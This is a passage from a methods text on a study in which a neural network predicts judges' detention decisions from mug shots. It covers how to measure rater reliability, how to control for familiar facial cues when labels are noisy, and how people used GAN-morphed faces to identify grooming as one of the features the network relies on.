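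Corrections of this kind become unstable when reliability is low. With 3.2 labels per image, an observed correlation of 0.30 is corrected to 0.51 if r is 0.14, but to 0.59 if r is 0.10. The corrections also remove only the errors that differ between raters. If a pleasant expression makes everyone rate a face as more competent, the formula counts that shared bias as part of what the label measures.

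### More images or more raters

With a fixed number of labels, a researcher can label many images once or fewer images several times. Labelling more images is usually better for finding out whether a label is related to a model's prediction score. When the relationship is weak, the precision of the result depends on the number of images multiplied by the reliability of their labels. For example, a single grooming label has a reliability of r = 0.14, so labelling 10,000 photographs once gives the same precision as 10,000 × 0.14 = 1,400 perfectly measured photographs. Labelling 1,000 photographs ten times each raises the reliability to 0.62, but gives the precision of only 1,000 × 0.62 = 620 perfectly measured photographs.

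This changes if the images themselves are expensive, for example because someone has to link each one to a court record. If obtaining an image costs as much as c labels, the best number of labels per image is

k = √(c(1 − r) / r)

When an image costs as much as four labels, that means five labels each for grooming and one for skin tone.

More raters are also worthwhile when the score of each individual image matters, as it does when a researcher picks out the tidiest faces or uses the label as a control in a regression, where noise leaves part of the cue's influence unaccounted for. The number of labels needed for a target reliability R is

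k = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R))

A reliability of 0.8 requires 25 labels per image for grooming, 7 for dominance (at the level of agreement Kramer and colleagues found), and 2 for skin tone.

All of these calculations require an estimate of r, so the first step is a pilot in which about ten people label each of 100 images. If the aim is to find a relationship and more images are cheap to obtain, researchers can then label each new image once. If the images have run out or their individual scores matter, researchers can add raters until the labels reach the target reliability.

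## Known determinants and unspoken knowledge

To decide whether a network has found anything new in mug shots, a researcher first has to establish what people already know about how faces affect decisions. Some of this knowledge is in published research, and some is common knowledge, such as the fact that men are more likely to be jailed than women. People can also rely on a cue they can't name, as when a stranger's face makes them uneasy and they don't know why. Experts such as defence lawyers may have learned things in court that neither psychologists nor the public know.

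Raters can score photographs for a cue once someone has named it. Unspoken knowledge has no name, so the researcher has to infer it from what people do, for example by asking raters or experts to predict judges' decisions from photographs alone.

A cue may be well known in one setting and untested in another. Researchers have linked competent-looking faces to success in elections, but judges may not respond to them. Ludwig and Mullainathan still count such cues as known, which is the cautious choice because it makes it harder to credit the network with a discovery.

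### The list for faces

People use many words to describe faces, but the words overlap. A face that looks honest usually looks kind as well. Oosterhof and Todorov (2008), in *The functional basis of face evaluation*, used this overlap to reduce people's descriptions to two dimensions. They started from the traits people mention when describing faces freely, then had people rate faces with neutral expressions on each trait.

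They then applied principal components analysis, which replaces many correlated ratings with a few weighted sums called components. The first component captures as much of the variance in the ratings as a single weighted sum can. The second captures as much of the rest as possible while being uncorrelated with the first. For example, if two ratings have equal variance and a correlation of 0.6, their sum accounts for (1 + 0.6) / 2 = 80% of their total variance.

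The first component was valence, meaning how positive an impression the face makes, and the second was dominance. Trustworthiness ratings closely approximate valence, so a researcher can estimate both components with two simple questions.

Ludwig and Mullainathan attribute 80% of the variation in judgements of character to these two dimensions, not 80% of the variation in everything a face shows. A scar or a swollen eye counts only to the extent that it changes those judgements. Ratings of trustworthiness and dominance only approximate the components that the 80% describes, so they probably capture a little less.

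Later research has challenged the model. Psychologists who used everyday photographs, which vary more in age and expression, found a third dimension that combined youth and attractiveness. An international team repeated the original study in 41 countries and found the two dimensions in every region using the original analysis, which forces the components to be uncorrelated. They found much less support for the model when they dropped this requirement. Some psychologists also argue that people learn mostly from their culture which features to associate with which traits. If so, the dimensions might differ between cultures.

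The third dimension is not a serious problem for the mug-shot study, because its list includes age and attractiveness. The other cues on the list come from research on stereotyping and on decisions outside the laboratory.

| Cue | Why it counts as known | Source of the measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, age | People stereotype by both | Jail records |
| Race | Studies of judges and other decision-makers find that it matters | Jail records |
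| Skin tone | People stereotype by skin colour as well as by race | Raters, 18 swatches |
| Stereotypically Black appearance | A 2006 study linked it to criminal-justice decisions | Raters, 1 to 9 |
| Trustworthiness, dominance | They approximate the two main dimensions of face judgements | Raters, 1 to 9 |
| Attractiveness, competence | Research links them to hiring and voting | Raters, 1 to 9 |

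The list includes skin tone and stereotypically Black appearance because everyone recorded as Black is in the same category, although people may react differently to lighter and darker faces. Recorded race may also differ from the race a judge perceives, so in one check Ludwig and Mullainathan replaced recorded race with the race that raters saw in the photograph.

### The endless list

A critic can always name another cue, such as a neck tattoo, bloodshot eyes or a contemptuous expression. The researcher could search all past research on human judgement and decide which findings might apply to judges, but Ludwig and Mullainathan point out that this would itself be a way of generating hypotheses, the task they wanted the network to help with.

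The researchers' own list of known determinants kept growing. After raters had named new features in the network's predictions, the researchers considered whether these might only be signs of drug use, mental illness or poverty. They also considered baby-facedness (large eyes, a small nose, a narrow chin and high eyebrows), which had mattered in experiments with mock trials. They collected new ratings for mental illness, poverty and baby-facedness, and used drug charges as a sign of drug use. These were sensible additions, but they were easier to think of once there was a specific feature to explain away.

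Researchers may need to measure only a few impressions of character, because the traits that people infer from faces are highly correlated with one another (*Understanding evaluation of faces on social dimensions*, 2008). Once a researcher has measured trustworthiness and dominance, adding "honest" or "aggressive" would probably add little information. These correlations don't help with physical details, since we can't infer from a trustworthiness rating whether someone has a tattoo.

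Another approach is to measure many cues at once, as Peterson and colleagues did in 2022 to build the ready-made model of facial impressions. In principle, it could score every mug shot on every attribute without more raters. The model failed on Ludwig and Mullainathan's mug shots, which they attribute to networks learning the particular patterns of pixels in their training images, whereas people recognise faces in any kind of picture. Even if the model had worked, it would have covered only the attributes somebody had thought to include.

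### The human guess

Ludwig and Mullainathan have people forecast the judge's decision. Each forecast combines all the cues the rater believes are relevant, including those they couldn't put into words. The researcher can then control for this single forecast instead of a long list of variables.

This was the purpose of the forecasting task on Prolific, which used pairs matched on gender, race and age. After the ten practice pairs, raters were right 51.4% of the time. With 595 raters judging 40 pairs each, the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points, so they did better than chance. But the average rater got only 20.6 of the 40 pairs right, compared with the 20 expected from random guessing.

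A fair comparison for this is the network's AUC of 0.576 among the defendants whom the researchers showed to the fifteen defence staff, in pairs matched on gender and race. The network's AUC of 0.625 is for randomly drawn pairs, many of which consist of a man and a woman, and the network can often order those correctly from gender alone. At 0.576, the network still did better than the raters, but by about half as much as 0.625 would suggest.

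### What a forecast leaves out

The guess can replace the list only if it reflects everything relevant that people know. But a rater may notice that a man is unshaven without believing that this affects judges, and will then leave it out of the guess. Whether such a cue counts as known is partly a matter of definition, because people recognize the cue but don't know that it influences the decision.

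People may give the wrong weights to cues they know about. Suppose raters think that scowls and tattoos both lead to detention and weight them equally, while judges respond only to scowls. The raters' guess is then the sum of the two cues. If the cues are unrelated and vary equally, the guess accounts for only half of the variance in scowling. A network that had learned to detect only scowls would still predict detention after the researcher controlled for the guess, so it would appear to have learned something new.

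Rating scowls and tattoos separately would solve this problem, because a regression can then give each cue its own weight. The guess therefore can't fully replace the list. It is most useful for cues nobody thought to list. Ludwig and Mullainathan control for both the guess and the listed cues.

### Noise in the guesses

A rater's pick between two photographs doesn't show how certain the rater was, so the researcher has to combine several picks to score each photograph. The working paper gives an average of 7.4 guesses per photograph. This seems to include the practice pairs, and without them the average would be about six.

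We can check how much these scores depend on the photographs. If every rater had tossed a coin, the share of picks that went to a photograph seen six times would have a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 6) = 0.20

or 0.18 if it was seen 7.4 times. The published regressions imply that the actual guesses had a standard deviation of about 0.16. (The standard error of a coefficient depends on how much the variable varies, so we can work backwards from it.) About a fifth of the photographs had no guess, yet the regressions include them, so the researchers presumably assigned them a fixed value. Leaving these out raises the standard deviation to about 0.18.

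The guesses therefore vary from photograph to photograph no more than coin tosses would. They can't be pure noise, because raters did slightly better than chance, but their reliability must be very low. Controlling for them removes only a small part of what people know. If the network's score still predicts detention afterwards, that may be because the guesses measure human knowledge poorly.

The 51.4% accuracy doesn't have this problem, because it averages over thousands of picks. It shows that one person looking at one pair knows very little about what the judge did. But if raters make different mistakes, the majority of 50 people looking at the same pair will be right more often than a single person. The study spread its raters over too many pairs to show how much better a crowd would do. Collecting many more guesses on fewer photographs would have produced a better control variable.

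### Learning from feedback

The feedback was meant to let raters discover which cues mattered, but judges' decisions are hard to predict from a face, so the feedback was often misleading. Suppose a rater finds a cue that identifies the detained defendant 58% of the time, about as often as the network does in matched pairs. There is a 42% chance that the cue will be correct in five or fewer of ten practice pairs, in which case the rater may well drop it. Even over all 50 pairs, about one rater in six would find the cue correct no more than half the time.

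In another task of the same length, raters saw pairs of synthetic faces that differed mainly in what changed the network's prediction, and the correct answer was the face with the higher prediction. Their accuracy soon reached nearly 70%. People can evidently learn from 50 pairs if the difference is clear and the feedback is consistent, but neither condition holds with real photographs and real decisions.

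Fifty pairs were therefore too few to show what people could learn from the photographs. The guesses mostly reflect raters' initial beliefs and whatever they picked up from unreliable feedback. To find out whether more practice would help, a researcher could give some raters several hundred pairs and check whether their accuracy is still rising at the end.

### What practitioners know

Before showing the defence staff any photographs, Ludwig and Mullainathan asked them what judges base detention decisions on. The staff talked about criminal records, judges' misunderstandings of the law, and judges' failure to appreciate the circumstances behind a record. Race was the only aspect of a defendant's appearance they mentioned.

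But their 360 forecasts from mug shots did contain information about the judges' decisions, so they evidently knew something about faces that they had not thought to mention. When the researchers asked again after the task, a few people mentioned grooming and one mentioned something like a full face, but other features came up more often.

The researchers then compared these forecasts with the network's score by using each to predict the judges' decisions.

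| Predictor of detention | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|
| Practitioners' guess | 0.0165 |
| Network's prediction score | 0.0166 |
| Both together | 0.0338 |

(Adjusted R² includes a small correction for the number of predictors.) The first two values add up to 0.0331, almost exactly the value for both together. If the practitioners and the network had relied on the same information, adding one to the other would have achieved little. For two predictors that are equally good on their own, the relationship is

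R² for both = 2 × R² for one / (1 + correlation between them)

Adding the second predictor doubles R² if its correlation with the first is 0 and adds nothing if the correlation is 1. The values in the table imply a correlation of about −0.02, so the practitioners' guesses were essentially unrelated to the network's score. Ludwig and Mullainathan conclude that the guesses and the score draw on largely different information, and that the practitioners do not already know what the network has found.

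Noise could also produce this result. If the practitioners and the network both responded to the same cue but measured it badly, their errors would be unrelated, so the correlation between them would be low and their R² values would nearly add up. A low correlation is good evidence of different information only when both measurements are reliable, but the study doesn't report how well the practitioners agreed with one another.

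The sample is also small. With 360 cases, a correlation has a margin of error of about ±0.10, and more if the cases are not independent, which is likely because only fifteen people made the forecasts. An R² of 0.0165 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.001 to 0.06, so the data can't show that the practitioners were as accurate as the network.

The practitioners' regression coefficient is nearly four times the crowd's, but this overstates the difference in skill. The difference of 29 percentage points is between a defendant whom the practitioners always picked and one whom they never picked, and most defendants were somewhere in between. Each pair contained one detained and one released defendant, so half of the practitioners' sample had been detained, compared with 23% of the crowd's. This higher detention rate alone makes the practitioners' coefficient about 40% larger.

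A fairer comparison is how often each group picked the detained defendants. The practitioners' average guess differed by about 4 percentage points between detained and released defendants (R² divided by the coefficient from the same regression, 0.0165 / 0.417), which corresponds to being right 52% of the time. The crowd's accuracy of 51.4% implies a difference of about 3 points. Experience in the courts may help, but these data show at most a slight advantage.

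A stronger test would ask several dozen practitioners, including prosecutors and former judges, to forecast the same few hundred pairs. Their average guess would be reliable enough that a low correlation with the network's score would mean the score captured something they didn't know.

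## How much of a model's output familiar cues explain

Once raters have scored the photographs for known determinants, a researcher can use two regressions to compare these ratings with the network's output. The score regression predicts the network's prediction score from the known determinants. The outcome regression predicts the judge's decision from both the prediction score and the known determinants.

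The score regression measures re-encoding, the extent to which the network's score only reproduces familiar cues in the pixels. If gender, age and the other measured cues accounted for all the variance in the score, R² would be 1 and the score would contain no other information. The remainder is the part of the score that these cues don't account for.

Even if familiar cues leave much of the network's output unexplained, the unexplained part may be prediction error rather than a discovery. The network learned from about 23,000 arrests, and chance patterns in them affect the scores it gives to new faces. If judges happened to detain most of the men with crooked noses in the training data, the network might give crooked noses a high score even though judges pay no attention to noses. Familiar cues would not explain that error. Ludwig and Mullainathan acknowledge that the unexplained part of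 their network's output could consist of such errors.

The outcome regression tests this by checking whether the score still predicts detention after the researcher controls for the known determinants. The score's coefficient is the same as the one we would get by using the remainder alone to predict the decision. If the remainder is all prediction error, the coefficient should be close to zero. A coefficient clearly above zero indicates signal in the remainder, provided the researcher has measured the known determinants well.

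The test works only on arrests outside the training data, because there the errors in the network's scores can match the judges' decisions only by chance.

### Results for the mug shots

Ludwig and Mullainathan ran both regressions on the 9,604 validation photographs. In the score regression, they added the known determinants in stages.

| Known determinants | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|
| Gender | 0.1954 |
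| Gender, age and race | 0.1992 |
| The above and skin tone | 0.2038 |
| The above and four traits (attractiveness, competence, dominance, trustworthiness) | 0.2195 |
| The above and the human guess | 0.2228 |

Gender does most of the work. Men's scores are 11.9 percentage points higher than women's on average, while ten years of age make a difference of only 0.6 points. Among the four traits, competence has the largest effect. According to the working paper, the score falls by 0.83 points when a face looks one standard deviation more competent. (The article gives 0.91, which is the effect of a full point on the nine-point scale.)

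Race and skin tone overlap, so their separate coefficients are hard to interpret. With gender and age held fixed, Black defendants' scores are 0.3 points higher than white defendants'. Adding skin tone to the regression changes this to 1.9 points lower but hardly changes R², so R² is a safer guide to how much the cues explain together.

The next table shows how well the score and the cues predict the judges' decisions.

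| Predictors | Score's coefficient | Adjusted R² | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction score | 0.696 | 0.0331 | 0.625 |
| Gender, age and race | – | 0.0101 | 0.560 |
| Four traits | – | 0.0049 | 0.549 |
| Gender, age, race, skin tone and traits | – | 0.0162 | 0.586 |
| Score and all these cues | 0.626 | 0.0370 | 0.633 |
| Score, cues and human guess | 0.617 | 0.0380 | 0.635 |

The score's coefficient falls by only 11%, from 0.696 to 0.617, when the regression includes every cue and the human guess. With a standard error of 0.043, it is still far from zero. If the labels are accurate, the network's score contains signal that the cues and the human guess don't capture.

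Ludwig and Mullainathan conclude that the familiar cues do not meaningfully reduce the score's predictive power. The score's coefficient supports this better than R² does. Adding the score to the demographic cues and traits raises R² from 0.0162 to 0.0370, a gain of 0.0208, compared with 0.0331 for the score alone. The other 0.0123, or 37% of the score's predictive power, overlaps with the familiar cues. The coefficient does not reflect this overlap because it measures the effect of a one-point difference in the score, which predicts almost as much among defendants with similar cues as among all defendants. But defendants with similar cues differ less in their scores, so the score separates them less well.

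By the same figures, the network captured about three-quarters of the signal in the familiar cues (0.0123 / 0.0162), though it captured some cues better than others. Other cues being equal, judges detained men 9.4 percentage points more often than women, and this gap falls to 2.3 points once the regression includes the score. The gap between the lightest and darkest skin tones falls only from 10.0 to 7.5 points. Ludwig and Mullainathan suggest that the network reconstructed some cues imperfectly because it had limited data.

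We can also estimate how much of the variance in the score is prediction error. If the scores were accurate, two groups whose scores differed by 10 points would also differ by 10 points in detention rates. The coefficient of 0.696 means they actually differ by about 7. Prediction error has this effect because it spreads the scores out without changing any decisions. If it is the only cause, it makes up about 30% of the variance. Familiar cues make up another 22%, which leaves roughly half as signal that those cues don't explain. But networks can exaggerate differences for other reasons, so these shares are only approximate.

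### When the labels are noisy

If raters' labels for a cue are noisy, controlling for them removes only part of the cue's influence, and the analysis can wrongly attribute the rest to the prediction score.

Psychologists face the same problem when they claim that a new questionnaire predicts something over and above an established one. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) uses simulations to show that the usual regressions produce false positives extremely often under conditions common in psychology. The rate was highest when samples were large and reliability was moderate, and in some cases it was close to 100%. The mug-shot study has a large sample, and some of its labels are only moderately reliable.

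A simple model shows how large the effect can be. The following derivation does not come from either of these papers. Let C be a familiar cue, such as how trustworthy a face looks, with a variance of 1. Suppose C is the only thing in the photograph that affects the judge, and that the network has learned only to detect C:

score = C + error with variance a

label = C + error with variance b

outcome = βC + influences unrelated to the photograph

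The errors are independent of C, of each other and of the other influences. When the score is the only predictor, its coefficient is β / (1 + a). When the label is also in the regression, the two coefficients have to reproduce the covariance of each predictor with the outcome, which is β for both:

(1 + a) × score coefficient + label coefficient = β

score coefficient + (1 + b) × label coefficient = β

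Solving these equations gives a score coefficient of βb / (a + b + ab). Dividing this by β / (1 + a) gives the share of its original coefficient that the score keeps:

share kept = b(1 + a) / (a + b + ab)

If the network has found nothing new, this share should be zero, but it is zero only when the labels are perfect (b = 0). A label with a reliability of 0.64 has b = 1/0.64 − 1, or about 0.56. With that label and a = 0.5, the score keeps 63% of its coefficient, even though it contains only a familiar cue and noise.

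A more accurate network makes the problem worse. If a = 0, the score measures the cue perfectly, so a noisy label adds no information. The score then keeps 100% of its coefficient, however many photographs the researcher collects.

The model also explains the pattern in Westfall and Yarkoni's simulations. A larger sample reduces the standard error without changing the share kept, so the false result becomes more statistically significant. When the new and established measures are equally noisy, the problem is worst at moderate reliability, because the control works when both are very reliable and the new measure predicts too little to notice when both are very unreliable. By the same algebra, the false contribution to R² is largest when both have a reliability of about 0.41.

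We can rewrite the formula in terms of quantities that a researcher can estimate:

share kept = (1 − reliability of the label) / (1 − R² of the score regression)

In the example, the score regression would have an R² of 0.64 / 1.5 = 0.43, and (1 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.43) is again 63%.

### What this means for the mug-shot claim

In the mug-shot study, the score kept 0.617 / 0.696 = 89% of its coefficient, and the score regression had an R² of 0.223. If we treat the known determinants as a single cue, noise alone would produce this result at a reliability of

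1 − 0.89 × (1 − 0.223) = 0.31

But gender comes from the jail records and has almost no measurement error, so we should deal with it separately. From the published figures, we can work out that controlling for gender alone would lower the score's coefficient to about 0.656. The other cues and the guess lower it further to 0.617, so it keeps 94%. They explain only 3.4% of the variance in the score that gender leaves unexplained. Noise in these measures could therefore account for the whole remaining coefficient only if their joint reliability were about

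1 − 0.94 × (1 − 0.034) = 0.09

Most of the measures are much more reliable than this. Age is on record, and the skin-tone and trait labels probably have reliabilities of about 0.77 or more, though the trait figures may be lower because some raters are more generous than others. The judges' impressions may also differ from those of online workers, which has the same effect as noise. But a reliability of 0.09 would mean that the workers' average ratings correlated at only 0.30 with the judges' impressions. This seems unlikely, because Kramer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.46 between two individual students rating trustworthiness.

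The score regression leads to the same conclusion. If the network had mainly re-encoded the four traits, its scores would correlate strongly with the trait ratings, even if those ratings were somewhat noisy. Dividing the 3.4% by a reliability of 0.77 raises it only to 4.4%, and a reliability of 0.5 would raise it to 7%. Noise in the ratings is therefore not a good explanation for the remainder.

The human guess is a much weaker control. Adding it to the other cues lowers the score's coefficient only from 0.626 to 0.617, and noise in the guesses could explain the entire remaining coefficient if their reliability were about 0.02. A reliability that low is possible because the guesses varied no more than coin tosses would. The outcome regression supports the claim that the network learned something beyond the listed cues, but gives almost no evidence that it learned something beyond what people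 know but can't put into words.

These calculations are rough because they treat several cues as one and assume that their errors are independent. They also leave out familiar cues that nobody measured. The outcome regression controls for an unmeasured cue only through its overlap with the measured ones, just as it would for a cue whose labels had a reliability of zero.

When Ludwig and Mullainathan used the race that raters perceived and added a rating of stereotypically Black appearance to the list, the score's coefficient was 0.624. When they added four other cues to the original list, one at a time, the coefficient was 0.617 with drug-possession charges, 0.611 with apparent mental illness, 0.609 with baby-facedness and 0.601 with apparent social status. None of these cues makes much difference, although their combined effect could be larger.

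### Better controls

The simplest remedy is to collect more labels per photograph. In the example above, raising the label's reliability from 0.64 to 0.90 would reduce the share kept from 63% to 25%, and raising it to 0.95 would reduce the share to 14%. The share falls slowly because even a little noise can produce a false result. The least reliable trait in the mug-shot study would need 14 labels per photograph to reach 0.90 and 29 to reach 0.95, but the validation photographs have only five each.

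An errors-in-variables model corrects the regression for noise that the researcher has already estimated. In the equations above, the label's variance is 1 + b, of which b is noise. Replacing 1 + b with 1 makes the score's coefficient exactly zero, as it should be for a network that has found nothing new.

This correction is sensitive to the estimate of reliability. If the true reliability is 0.64 but the researcher assumes 0.60, the corrected coefficient would be negative, at −23% of the original. A researcher should therefore repeat the analysis with several plausible reliabilities and check whether the conclusion changes.

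Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which treat the cue as an unobserved quantity that several measurements reflect. These models estimate the noise and the regression coefficients together, so their standard errors can allow for uncertainty about both. Researchers with only one measurement of the cue can still calculate how reliable that measurement would have to be for their conclusion to hold, according to a blog post from PLOS, the journal's publisher. The thresholds of 0.31 and 0.09 above are simple versions of this calculation.

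Researchers can also use one half of the raters as an instrument for the other. An instrument is a variable that is related to the true cue but not to the errors in the measurement that needs correcting. For each photograph, the researcher would:

1. Divide the raters into two halves at random and average the labels within each half.
2. Predict the first half's average from the second half's average and the prediction score.
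3. Use this predicted value as the control in the outcome regression.

The first half's errors are unrelated to either variable used to predict its average, so they don't carry over into the predicted value. The regression in step 2 also gives the second half's average less weight the noisier it is. In the model above, the score's coefficient would again be zero in a large sample. Swapping the halves and averaging the two results uses all the labels.

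Both the instrument and the errors-in-variables model fail when the score copies the cue perfectly, because the data then can't distinguish the score from the cue. This would show up in the score regression as an R² close to 1 after correction for noise. None of these remedies removes errors that all raters share, because both halves of the raters will make the same mistakes.

### Curves and combinations

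Both regressions assume that cues have straight-line effects that add up. Under these assumptions, an extra point of dominance changes the score by the same amount at the bottom of the scale as at the top, and by the same amount for men as for women. A network can learn more complicated patterns. If judges react only to extremely dominant faces, a network that has learned this will still predict detention after the researcher controls for dominance with a straight line. The researcher could then mistake the remaining effect of dominance for a new cue.

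Ludwig and Mullainathan allowed for nonlinear relationships by replacing the linear terms for skin tone and the four traits with indicators for different levels of each. The R² of the regression predicting the score rose from 0.223 to 0.250, so the network responds to these cues nonlinearly. But the score's coefficient in the outcome regression fell only from 0.617 to 0.607, which means that nonlinearity explains very little of the remaining signal.

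They also ran the regressions separately by gender and by race, again with the indicators, so that the effects of the other cues could differ between groups.

| Defendants | Number | R² of score regression | Score's coefficient in outcome regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 7,511 | 0.078 | 0.603 |
| Women | 2,092 | 0.199 | 0.538 |
| Black | 6,673 | 0.315 | 0.592 |
| Not Black | 2,931 | 0.142 | 0.569 |

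Among men, the familiar cues explain less than 8% of the variance in the score, because gender no longer contributes. The gender gap in the network's scores also depends heavily on race. Men's scores are 14.4 points higher than women's among Black defendants and 5.9 points higher among other defendants. The judges' decisions show a similar pattern. In regressions that also control for the features raters later named, the gender gap in detention is 12.5 points among Black defendants and 2.8 points among other defendants.

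A regression with a single coefficient for gender misses this combination of gender and race and leaves it in the remainder. Calculated from the published coefficients, the combination accounts for roughly 2% of the variance in the score. It re-encodes two familiar cues, even though it can look like a new signal. But the score's coefficient stays between 0.54 and 0.60 in all four groups, so combinations with gender or race explain only a small part of the remaining signal.

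More complicated combinations could still matter, such as a particular mix of age, skin tone and perceived competence. A researcher could look for them by training a second model, on separate data, to predict the outcome from the known determinants alone, and then using its prediction as the control in the outcome regression.

Noise affects combinations of cues more than single cues. If two unrelated cues each have a reliability of 0.8, their product (with each cue measured from its average) has a reliability of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A flexible model fitted to noisy labels may therefore miss combinations that a network can detect directly in the pixels.

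### Completeness

The score regression compares the familiar cues with the network's output, including its errors. We can instead ask how much of the predictable variation in judges' decisions the cues capture. Fudenberg, Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan (2022) call this share completeness in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*:

completeness = (naive error − theory's error) / (naive error − best model's error)

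Here, the naive prediction is that every defendant has a 23.3% chance of detention. The theory is the regression on demographic cues, skin tone and traits, and the best available model of the face combines these with the score and the human guess. If we measure error by squared differences, completeness is the ratio of the two R² values:

0.0162 / 0.0380 = 43%

The corresponding calculation with AUC gives (0.586 − 0.5) / (0.635 − 0.5) = 64%. By either measure, familiar cues account for a much larger share of what is predictable from the face than the 22% from the score regression. The difference arises mainly because prediction error adds to the variance of the score but not to the predictable variation in the decisions.

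Both parts of the ratio are uncertain. More reliable labels would raise completeness by improving the theory's predictions, while a better network would lower it by revealing more predictable variation. With a few simple variables and plenty of data, a researcher can find the best possible prediction by averaging the outcomes of identical cases. No two photographs are identical, so for images the benchmark can only be the best model built so far.

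## Getting people to name what the model responds to

Familiar cues account for 22% of the variance in the mug-shot network's score, but the regressions don't identify what accounts for the rest. To find out, Ludwig and Mullainathan needed raters to describe features that nobody had listed. They made morphed pairs, which are pairs of synthetic faces that differ mainly in what changes the score. They didn't use real photographs because any two real faces differ in many ways, most of them unrelated to the score, and some of these differences will separate a small set of high-scoring faces from low-scoring ones by chance.

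### Why heatmaps are not enough

The most widely used explanations of image models are heatmaps, also called saliency maps. If m(x) is the model's score for an image x, the gradient of m(x) lists, for each pixel, how much the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. A heatmap highlights the pixels with the largest values.

Heatmaps work well for finding an object. A heatmap for a cat detector might highlight the eyes, ears and whiskers but not the tail, which shows that the detector depends on the head. It doesn't show whether longer or shorter whiskers would make the cat look more like a dog. The gradient has a sign for every pixel, but we can't translate "this pixel should be darker" into "the whiskers should be longer".

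Heatmaps are even less useful when a feature has no particular location. Ludwig and Mullainathan trained a network to predict age from mug shots and made a heatmap for one of the faces. The heatmap highlighted almost the whole face, because nearly every part of a face changes with age. *Explaining in Style* (2021), a paper by researchers at Google, makes the same criticism of heatmaps when the feature is size or colour. If a heatmap can't convey age, which everyone recognises, raters are unlikely to discover an unfamiliar trait from one.

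### How morphing works

We could instead change the pixels in the direction of the gradient and look at the result, but most combinations of pixel values don't look like anything, and faces make up a tiny part of all possible images. When the researchers tried this with the age network, the predicted age changed but the picture stopped looking like a realistic face. Some almost invisible changes to an image can also alter a network's output dramatically, and raters would learn nothing from looking at the resulting images, which are called adversarial examples.

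Morphing therefore needs a model of what mug shots look like. The researchers used a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator produces synthetic images, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real ones. As the discriminator improves, the generator has to produce more realistic images that the discriminator classifies as real. The generator makes each image G(z) from a list of numbers z, which represents a point in a "latent space" of faces. Its images resemble only its training data, so a generator trained on mug shots would not produce a celebrity portrait.

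In its simplest form, the procedure is:

1. Pick a random point z and generate the face G(z).
2. Calculate the score m(G(z)) and the direction in the latent space in which it rises fastest.
3. Take a small step in that direction: new z = z + step size × gradient of m(G(z)) with respect to z.
4. Repeat this, typically hundreds of times, until the score has changed enough.

To lower the score, the researcher steps in the opposite direction. The generator produces every face along the path, so each should look like a real mug shot. Neighbouring points in the latent space must produce similar faces, or a small step could turn one person into another. In one published example, the two ends of the path have predicted detention rates of 13% and 41%, compared with an average of 23% for real defendants.

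### From morphed pairs to a named feature

Raters on Prolific each saw 50 morphed pairs, drawn at random from a set of 100. For each pair, they picked the face they thought had the higher score, and then learned the right answer. At the end, they described the differences they had noticed. Three research assistants grouped these descriptions into categories, and other workers then rated real photographs on the most common category.

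Ludwig and Mullainathan first tested the procedure on age. After the ten practice pairs, raters picked the older face 97.8% of the time, and 81.5% of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour. The procedure can therefore recover a known feature without hints from the researchers. But age is an easy test, because everyone has words for it and a network can predict almost perfectly from a mug shot whether someone is older than the median. The detention network is much less accurate, and nobody knew beforehand whether there was a word for what it had learned.

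Fifty-four raters saw pairs of morphed images and guessed which defendant would be detained. They were barely better than chance at first, but their accuracy rose by more than 10 percentage points over 20 pairs and reached 67% after 30. Their descriptions often included words such as "shaved", "cleaner", "moustache" and "scruffy". Nearly 40% of the raters described how well groomed the defendant looked (a footnote gives 35%).

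Raters could reach 67% accuracy in two ways. A third of them could have worked out the difference and always answered correctly while the rest guessed, or everyone could have used a cue that gave the right answer in two-thirds of the pairs. The researchers could distinguish these by comparing the accuracy of raters who mentioned grooming with that of the others. If raters had learned about grooming from the pairs, those who mentioned it should have been more accurate.

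The 343 Mechanical Turk workers then rated real mug shots for grooming. In the validation data, grooming alone explains 2.5% of the variance in the prediction score (R² = 0.0247), and the true figure is probably higher because the ratings are noisy. The score is 1.74 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in grooming. Few other cues explain more of the variance. Adding grooming to a regression that already includes gender raises R² by 0.030, slightly more than the 0.027 from adding age, race, skin tone, the four traits and the human guess together.

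### The inkblot objection

Independent raters stop the researchers from reading their own ideas into the pictures, as people do with ink blots, but the raters could do this too. Ludwig and Mullainathan respond mainly that many raters named the same thing. The research assistants also sorted the descriptions fairly consistently. When one assistant put a comment in a category, another agreed 60% of the time, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

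Raters might agree because they share a prejudice, such as the belief that judges jail scruffy men. But if that prejudice had been enough to answer correctly, they would have done well from the start. They improved with feedback, which suggests that they learned something from the pairs.

The researchers also checked whether agreement depended on which pairs people saw. Among raters who had 21 or fewer pairs in common with someone who mentioned grooming, 31% mentioned it too, compared with 35% overall. This is a weak test, because two raters who each see 50 of 100 pairs will have 25 in common on average. A stronger test would use two separate sets of pairs, made from different starting faces, and show each rater only one set.

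The ratings of real photographs are the best evidence against the objection, because they don't depend on the synthetic faces. If raters had only imagined the difference in grooming, we wouldn't expect the new ratings to correlate with the network's score. But with 9,604 photographs, an R² of 0.0004 would be statistically significant, so a vague stereotype slightly related to the score would also produce a significant correlation. The comparison with the other cues is more convincing, since grooming explains more of the score than most features that psychologists would have suggested.

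A placebo test, which the article doesn't report, would also help. The researchers could shuffle the detention outcomes among the training photographs, train another network on the shuffled data, and use its score to make morphed pairs. If raters still mentioned grooming nearly 40% of the time, this would suggest that the generator tends to vary hair and beards regardless of the score, or that raters notice these features first.

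### Holding grooming constant

Grooming explains only a small part of the score, so the researchers repeated the procedure to look for something else. They wanted new morphed pairs with different scores but the same level of grooming. (They also held skin tone constant, because it correlates with grooming.)

The obvious way to keep grooming constant is to calculate the direction that raises the detention score and remove the part that changes grooming. This requires knowing how well groomed each synthetic face looks. Raters would have to judge the candidate faces at each of the hundreds of steps before the next could begin. A network could predict grooming instead, but its mistakes would accumulate from step to step, because moving towards a higher detention score also tends to move towards poorer grooming.

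They instead changed the detention network's training data. They matched each detained defendant with a released defendant who had the same level of grooming, and trained a new network on these pairs. Grooming doesn't help to predict detention in the matched data, so the new network shouldn't learn to use it. Following the gradient of its score should then leave grooming roughly unchanged.

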